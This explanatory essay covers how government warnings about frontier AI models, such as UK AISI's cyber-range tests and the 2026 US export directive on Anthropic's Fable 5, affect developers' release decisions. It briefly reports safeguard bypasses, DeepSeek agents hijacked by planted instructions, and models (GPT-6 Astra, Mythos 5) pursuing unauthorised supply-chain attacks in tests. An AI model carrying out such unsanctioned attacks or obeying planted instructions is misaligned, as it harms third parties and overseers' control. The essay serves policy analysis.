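# Who acts on a government warning about an AI model, and whether it changes the developer's release decision

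## Official warnings, and how they differ from orders

An official warning about an AI model is a public statement by a government body that a named model, or a class of models, carries a stated risk. It creates no legal duty. The usual subject is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model's developer, the company that trains it, makes the release decision: whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Britain and the United States both have government units that test frontier models, often before the public can use them, but neither unit can block a release. The British unit can publish its findings, as the American unit could until June 2026. The effect of a published warning depends on how other people respond to it.

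The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) issued a fairly typical warning on 1 December 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and tested whether three OpenAI models could break into it. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

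No human defenders were watching the network during the test, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. UK AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do but little about the version on sale. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

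Alongside the results, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own. He addressed all his advice to organisations that might be attacked, telling them to cut needless internet exposure, patch within hours and rehearse recovery. Neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* mentions any request to OpenAI.

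### Who tests the models, and what early access gives them

UK AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models". It is not a regulator and apparently does not want to become one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped instead to contribute to shared technical standards.

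Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Both units depend on pre-deployment access, a developer's agreement to let a government body test a model before release. CAISI described this testing in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can learn what the model is able to do, including things the finished product would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

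A government tester can know a good deal about a model months before any customer does, but it cannot veto the release. CAISI described its agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the developer hears the findings and then decides what to do. A developer could presumably also decline to share its next model, and a unit that depends on voluntary access has to consider that before publishing unflattering findings.

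### The range of release decisions

A developer has at least five options for release, though public debate tends to treat the decision as yes or no. A warning bears on each option differently.

The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the model. According to Inc. Russia's summary, UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) states that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before public release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. Governments and outside researchers then risk learning late what the models can do. A warning timed to the public release would come after those months of internal use.

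With limited access, the developer chooses who can use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find many unknown software flaws. It promised not to release the model to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. While access was still restricted, UK AISI published an assessment calling the model "a step up over previous frontier models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

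General release means that anyone who signs up can use the model, either from the developer or through a cloud company. Some general releases withhold certain functions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect and block possibly harmful requests, especially cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. The two kinds of general release are not sharply distinct, since ordinary commercial models also refuse some requests, but a release is better described as withholding functions when the developer has blocked a whole area of the model's abilities.

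Finally, a developer can publish the model's parameters (its weights) so that anyone can download and run it. With every other option, the developer can later add a safeguard, drop some users or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A warning about one can still reach its users, but it can no longer influence the decision to release that model. Open-weight models also limit how long a warning about a closed model is useful, because they catch up with closed models. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

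### Warnings, designations and binding orders

A government worried about a model can publicly issue a warning, apply a designation, or give the developer a binding order. A designation is a formal label that triggers legal duties for some buyers or contractors. A binding order is a legal command enforceable by penalty.

| | Who must act | What they must do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
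| Official warning | Nobody | Nothing | Release as planned |
| Designation | The buyers or contractors whom the law ties to the label | Stop using the product, or meet conditions | Sell to everyone else |
| Binding order | The developer, and sometimes its customers | Obey, or face a penalty | Comply while it contests or negotiates |

A clear American example of a warning is CAISI's evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. Agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. When evaluators used a common bypass technique, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI wrote that these weaknesses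 may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and national security. Even after a warning this pointed, American companies could lawfully keep using DeepSeek.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026, after which the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use the company's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Some cases are hard to classify as either warnings or orders. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely in July 2026, the government had it preview them with a restricted group. DW reported that OpenAI "was also asked" to limit the rollout to vetted partners, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". A private request is not a warning, because it gives the public nothing to act on. It is not an order either, though a developer may find it hard to tell how free it is to refuse.

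### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, issued without a prior warning, illustrates what a warning lacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the export control directive it received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

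The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its terms allowed American citizens to keep using them. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide the same day. Anthropic's other models remained available.

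The duties also applied to businesses other than the developer. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called the two models automatically, because a business could inadvertently export a controlled service whenever a foreign employee used one.

According to Anthropic, the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model pointed out some software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. In its posts, Anthropic does not say how the report reached the government. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions a second reported reason, that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models.

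Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It complained that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that models already on the market could find the same flaws. Applying this standard to everyone, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but that this directive did not meet that description.

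On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its earlier return is a little surprising. It suggests that officials cared at least as much about who was using the model as about how well the safeguards worked. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

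In the meantime, Anthropic had developed a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also committed to giving government testers wider pre-release access, sharing information about bypasses faster, and providing computing resources for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* presents the lifting of the controls as a result of security commitments.

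The strength of the government's case is hard to judge because so much of the public record comes from Anthropic. The company tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. That is a strong reply if it is right, but Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was by then under instructions not to publish, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what the government's testers concluded.

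Anthropic thought the evidence was weak but took the models down within hours because the order was binding. If CAISI had only published the Amazon finding, Anthropic could have responded with its own tests and left Fable 5 running, and the outcome would have depended on whom customers believed. Unlike a binding order, a warning has to convince someone to have any effect. That makes it slower and less certain, but it also means the issuing body has to show its evidence if it wants a result.

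### Who can issue a warning now

In the same month as the directive, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented an executive order on AI security that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. Officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. Testing continued inside the government, but analysts doubted that security agencies would keep sharing results with the public if they gained more control over it.

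On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had finalised voluntary cybersecurity tests for the most advanced American models, but did not immediately explain how it would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The halt in CAISI's publishing had sounded temporary, but CAISI had still not resumed by 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

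A small budget and frequent changes of director also weaken the unit. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The White House pushed out one director in April within days of his hiring, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, the head of the parent institute was acting director.

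There have been small exceptions to the silence. In July UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. In late October Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop covered the release in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A partner published both, and neither was a warning about a particular American model.

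CAISI's better-known public assessments from before the halt also fell short of neutral consumer advice. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation came with a statement from Lutnick that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to independent measurements that showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI did once publish evaluations of American models, in late 2024, when it was under its earlier name and worked with its British counterpart to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. But readers of its more recent work could reasonably wonder whether it would have published an unfavourable finding about an American company.

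UK AISI, by contrast, has published steadily. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it examined an embarrassing incident in one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Its letter to the Prime Minister, published on 30 November, warned about a whole class of systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable models. UK AISI stressed that it remained highly uncertain. It plans to follow the letter with draft industry standards, which will be voluntary.

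For now, the most likely source of a public warning about an American frontier model is a British research institute. The US government has legal power over the developer but has told its own testers to keep quiet. The developer would not have to answer a British warning, nor would American customers have to read it, so anyone who acted on it would do so voluntarily.

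## From a published warning to a cost for the developer

A non-binding warning can change a release decision only if some audience, meaning a group outside the issuing body that could act on the warning, hears and believes it. The audience must also face a decision that the warning is relevant to, have some way to act, and act in time. The developer must then lose something it would have kept by delaying or fixing the model. A channel is the path from the warning through one audience to such a loss.

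Channels are less reliable than they look, because an audience acts on a warning only if it hears it, believes it, has a relevant decision to make, and has both the means and the time to act. If, purely for illustration, an audience met each of these five conditions in turn 80% of the time, it would act on about 33% of warnings. At 50% for each condition, it would act on about 3%.

### Research on disclosure

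Governments have used published information to change companies' behaviour for more than a century. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen such policies, fifteen of them American, from restaurant hygiene grades to company accounts. Under this approach, which they call targeted transparency, the law makes an organisation publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices, to serve a defined public purpose. An official warning about an AI model has no standard format and no law requires anybody to publish it, but it relies on much the same sequence of events.

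They call that sequence the action cycle. Users take in the new information and choose differently. The organisation notices, works out why, and improves its product or practice. By their definitions, a policy has effects once people change their behaviour, but it is effective only if the organisation's response advances the policy's aim. A warning that led a hundred companies to drop a model would have effects, but it would not be effective if the developer went on releasing as before.

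*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) identifies the most important condition for a disclosure policy's success as fit with the routine decisions of both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it. Most people give a decision limited attention and rely on rules of thumb, so a new fact has to be worth knowing, easy to understand, and available when they choose. Los Angeles restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, so diners can use it without extra effort, and the restaurant then sees the effect in its revenue. Of eight policies that the book compares closely, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting had become a deep part of the disclosing organisations' own decisions.

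Car rollover ratings are probably the nearest parallel to AI testing, because the American government tests each car model itself and publishes a rating of one to five stars. In 2001, thirty sport utility vehicles received one or two stars and only one received four. By 2005, twenty-four received four stars and only one received as few as two. Fung and colleagues cautiously call this a success. But the ratings followed a national scandal over tyre failures and rollovers that had killed 271 people, so carmakers had other reasons to improve their designs. In 2005 Congress also told regulators to set a binding minimum standard, which the industry had resisted for a generation.

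*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on case studies of environmental rules, finds that disclosure often fails to change behaviour. It argues that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive the improvements people credit to them, and that disclosure shows most promise when it works through a legal mechanism. If the same is true of AI, a warning matters mainly when a developer expects an order or a lawsuit to follow.

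Who bears the harm may explain part of the disagreement. Diners avoid a dirty kitchen to protect themselves, but most of a polluting factory's customers do not live near it. Warnings about AI models can involve either kind of harm. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents were easy to hijack described a danger to the people using them. UK AISI's finding that the Astra models could break into a defended network mostly concerns people who have not bought Astra. Customers have a much stronger reason to act on a warning like CAISI's. Some buyers, such as firms that test their clients' defences, might even see a warning like UK AISI's as a reason to buy the model.

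### Where the chain breaks

CAISSI no longer publishes its findings, so nobody can act on them. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the unit had stopped releasing its reports, according to the Associated Press. The AP contrasted the unit's practice with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and set national standards.

Publication does not guarantee that anyone learns much, either. A 1996 American law required water authorities to report contaminants to their customers, but the reports used technical terms and could be a year out of date. In its report, the water authority in Washington, D.C., told customers that their water was safe while officials knew of lead contamination.

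Whether people believe a warning depends on how independent the issuer is and on its past warnings. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry now that its staff informally report to a White House office. Others thought that being closer to the president would give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. If both are right, its warnings would reach more people but be trusted less. A developer can also often answer an unwelcome result with a different test because, according to the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

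People also come to believe vague warnings less. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for terrorist threats, hoping that agencies, businesses and the public would take precautions suited to each level. Few people knew what to do when the colour changed, and Fung and colleagues report that many individuals and organisations came to ignore the scale.

Even a credible warning may not inform any choice its audience has to make. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. People seldom see data on nearby factories' toxic emissions while looking for a house, although the data are public. An account of attack runs on a simulated network is useful to a security team, but a purchasing department would probably get more from a plain statement of which uses to avoid.

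Some audiences understand a risk but have no good way to respond. American employers must provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals, and workers in one study understood only about 60% of the information in them. Better sheets would solve only part of the problem, because a worker who understands the hazard must still find another job or persuade a manager to switch chemicals. A company that has built its product around a single AI model is in a somewhat similar position, at least in the short run.

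Action can also come too late. American law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but the company has usually made the decision well before then. The notice helps workers prepare but rarely lets them change the employer's mind. A warning issued a few days before a model's launch could likewise fail to change the release decision if the developer has already reserved computing capacity and signed up customers.

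Finally, a developer may lose very little even when the audience hears the whole warning. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed by the following week. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record. The statement did not stop the sale, but it did not come from a government, and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it.

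All these failures affect the developer only by changing what it expects. Fung and colleagues note that managers sometimes improve a product before customers demand it, because they foresee how customers will react. A developer that gives a government body pre-deployment access may hear the findings before the public does, so the prospect of publication can influence it. CAISSI's silence removes this pressure as well as the warnings, because a developer that expects no publication has no public reaction to fear.

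### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. A customer can exit by cancelling a contract, or use voice by staying and demanding better safeguards. A legislator who calls the developer to a hearing also uses voice.

When customers leave, the developer loses revenue but learns little about why. A food company may blame a rival's advertising for falling cereal sales when the real reason is that shoppers are reading the nutrition label. Similarly, if customers left in the month when an official warning appeared and a competitor cut its prices, the developer could blame the price cut and not learn which safeguard had worried them.

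Unlike exit, voice lets people name the fault and the remedy, but the developer can ignore it unless doing so would have consequences. A large customer's complaint matters to the developer because the customer might leave, and a legislator's because the legislator might pass a law. Hirschman also pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice, since those who care most about quality tend to leave first. If the most safety-conscious customers all dropped a model after a warning, the remaining customers would be less likely to press for changes.

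### A rule for the developer's decision

A simple rule puts the pieces together. The developer delays if

**sum over audiences of (p × L × a) > G**

For each audience, p is how much the warning raises the chance that it acts. L is the developer's loss if it does act. The avoidable share, a, is the fraction of that loss that the developer escapes by delaying, restricting or fixing the model. G is the gain from releasing now instead of later, which consists of the sales that a delay would permanently lose plus whatever the developer gains by being early. G is usually less than the revenue the model would earn during the delay, because a delayed model still earns money after release.

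A hypothetical developer can release a model today or wait one month. An official warning has just appeared, and releasing today is worth $500m to the developer. This figure and those below are invented.

| Audience | Added chance that it acts (p) | Loss if it acts (L) | Expected loss (p × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 0.2 | $600m | $120m |
| Government | 0.5 | $600m | $300m |
| Cloud host | 0.02 | $10bn | $200m |
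| Insurers | 0.3 | $50m | $15m |
| Investors | 0.05 | $1bn | $50m |
| **Total** | | | **$685m** |

If the developer can avoid all of these losses by waiting (a = 1), waiting saves $685m and costs $500m, so it delays. If it can avoid only half (a = 0.5), waiting would save $342.5m, which is less than the $500m cost, so it releases. Waiting breaks even when the developer can avoid about 73% of the losses.

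The government and the cloud host can each change the developer's decision. Without the government's $300m the total falls to $385m, and without the cloud host's $200m it falls to $485m. In either case the developer releases, even if every loss is avoidable. Removing any one of the other three audiences would not change the result. The cloud host has only a one-in-fifty chance of acting, but the developer would lose $10bn if it did, which averages to $200m. No developer could estimate such a small chance with much confidence, and a cautious one might give the possible $10bn loss more weight than the average suggests.

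The rule also limits how long a delay can last. If each further month costs another $500m, a two-month wait costs $1bn, which is more than all the losses combined, so the developer would wait about six weeks at most. A warning about a flaw that takes six months to fix would fail to delay the release, unless a partial fix won back most of the audiences.

A warning may lead a developer to limit a release even when delaying it would cost too much. Suppose that limiting the model to vetted customers for a month costs $150m and avoids 30% of the expected losses, or $205.5m. The developer would then be $55.5m better off than with a full release. If a full delay would avoid only half of the expected losses, it would leave the developer $157.5m worse off than a full release.

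### How timing and wording change the avoidable share

A developer has no reason to change its plans because of a loss it will suffer whatever it does. A warning can therefore be alarming, widely believed and very expensive for the developer without influencing the release. Whether it influences the release depends largely on what the issuing body writes and when.

A warning gives the developer more reason to fix the model if it says what would get the warning withdrawn. Suppose a testing body promises to withdraw its warning once the model's safeguards block a certain share of attacks. The developer can then estimate the cost of the fix, and customers know when they can reasonably come back. Without a stated condition, the developer might spend a month on repairs and find that no customers return.

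This approach suits some findings better than others. After a warning like CAISI's about DeepSeek, a developer could try to reduce the share of malicious requests its model complies with. The Astra results come from tests without the cyber safeguards, so better safeguards would not change them. A testing body could still set a condition for the version on sale, but it would have to test that version separately.

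Developers may also game the conditions. Some companies have reported lower toxic emissions by changing how they estimated them, and some schools teach to the test. A developer could similarly train its safeguards to block the testers' examples and little else. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier worked against the technique that Amazon had reported, but that alone is weak evidence of how it handles other techniques. A testing body can partly guard against gaming by keeping some test cases secret.

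Publishing a warning after release lowers the avoidable share, *a*, because some customers have already reacted and a delay can no longer prevent harm the model has already done. Reversing the release is also harder, because withdrawing the model would hurt customers who have built it into their work. The developer can still add safeguards or restrict access, so the avoidable share seldom falls to zero unless the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it.

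A warning about a whole class of models lowers *a* for a different reason. If a customer has lost confidence in every frontier model, no single developer can win it back by fixing its own model. UK AISI's letter of 30 November, about the limits of current safety techniques, puts less pressure on any one company for this reason. The letter may well be accurate, and a government deciding on new laws could find it more useful than a report on one product. But a developer that delayed a release in response would bear the whole cost of the delay, while most of the reasons for the customer's doubts would remain.

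### What the rule leaves out

The rule takes G as fixed, although it depends on what rivals do. In an essay covered by WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead that delayed for six weeks would lose half its lead if its rivals kept going, but much less if they delayed too. A warning about all frontier models could therefore reduce G even as it reduces a, if each developer expected the others to wait.

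Developers have found it hard to keep promises to hold back regardless of what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the new version no longer commits the company to pausing development if it thinks its models are unsafe.

The rule also adds up the expected losses from each audience as if the audiences acted independently. Suppose the cloud host in the example has a 10% chance of acting if the government acts, and no chance otherwise. The host's overall chance of acting then rises from 2% to 5%, which raises the developer's expected loss from the host from $200m to $500m and the total to $985m. Persuading the government therefore puts much more at risk for the developer than the government's own business. However, the total may count some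 business customers twice, because they reach the model through the cloud host.

The table omits the press and legislators because they mostly act by influencing other audiences. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Democratic lawmakers took up the report and called for oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading the same day. The timing is suggestive at most, since the IBTimes UK article doesn't show that the Axios report caused the fall.

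Developers may also care about safety for its own sake. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him acknowledging "costly delays". UK AISI's letter came out the same day, so its publication cannot have caused a decision the company had already made.

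Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic paused the release out of conscience or under pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a developer that assumes investors will punish it for waiting may be overestimating G.

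A government tester can also change a developer's release decision by privately reporting a flaw that the developer had missed. Publishing the warning adds pressure when the developer already knows about the flaw and would prefer to release anyway.

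## Government agencies as customers

A government that warns about a model may also be paying to use it. Its agencies can act on a warning more directly than most audiences because they write their own contracts and have some control over what their suppliers use. They can set contract terms, use approval lists, exclude a vendor, and impose conditions on contractors. The Trump administration used all four measures against Anthropic in 2026, though not in response to a safety warning.

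### How agencies control what they buy

An agency can refuse to sign a contract unless the developer accepts a particular term. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that developers could not forbid uses the law allows. An official could presumably use a similar memo to require a model's safeguards to block a stated share of attacks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the memo and gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed.

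Agencies can use approval lists to screen products before anyone signs a contract. In June 2025 Anthropic's Claude models received a high-level authorisation under FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP certification covers the service's security, but an agency could also require a test of the model's behaviour before listing it. Agencies can also remove a product quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its AI platform the same day President Trump told it to do so.

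Two American laws also let agencies exclude a vendor by designating it a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those that command forces or form part of a weapon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers information technology more broadly and lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts.

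An exclusion applies to contractors through standard clauses in their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may have to find out where they use the excluded product, report it, and stop using it on government work if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether this extends to a contractor's own office work depends on the case. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer gives them specific written direction. National Law Review (2026) described certification requests that varied in scope and wording between contracting offices, so a contractor could not safely reuse its answer from one contract on another.

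### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated those restrictions as a security risk.

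In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

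On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

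Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and went beyond it, writing that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

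Agencies obeyed the president within days, without waiting for a technical finding. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, on 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An agency that had only read a warning would have to decide for itself whether changing suppliers was worth the trouble.

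Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, citing both laws. He based his justification on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on 4 March he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

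Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Hegseth had claimed in his post that the designation reached much further, and contractors had to decide which version to believe.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for challenges. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the challenge. The judges described the harm as a "relatively contained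 risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war.

So the Pentagon kept replacing Claude with other providers' models, including OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini. By June the move was about two-thirds complete, Michael said, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

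The designation was not based on a finding that Claude was dangerous. Government lawyers conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. They also stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, after the company gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. If anything, the Pentagon complained that Claude had too many restrictions. The case therefore tests what government purchasing power can do to a developer, and only indirectly what would follow a safety warning.

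### What the courts required

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The law also requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that they were not, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post.

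Anthropic also had no proper chance to respond before it was designated a security risk. Lin held that the government must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the company respond at least in writing, unless the government can show real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. An earlier exchange might well have made a difference, because the company could easily have explained that it has no access to deployed models.

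The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ban still had some effect, as several law firms told clients before the injunction that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with the company. Lin also found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

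Her order left agencies free to decline Claude or switch to a competitor by lawful means, but it barred them from punishing Anthropic for its views or extending the punishment to other companies' unrelated business.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on FASCSA's wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use, and held that this requires no hostile motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

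| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Systems covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Must the agency show bad intent? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Advance notice | Due process required it here, despite the statute's silence | The statute requires it, except in urgent cases |
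| Position in November 2026 | Lin had set the designation aside | The designation remained in force |

Under FASCSA, a supplier ordinarily gets notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded. According to Mondaq, the judges treated the Pentagon's failure to follow that procedure as harmless error. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges also cited urgency, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

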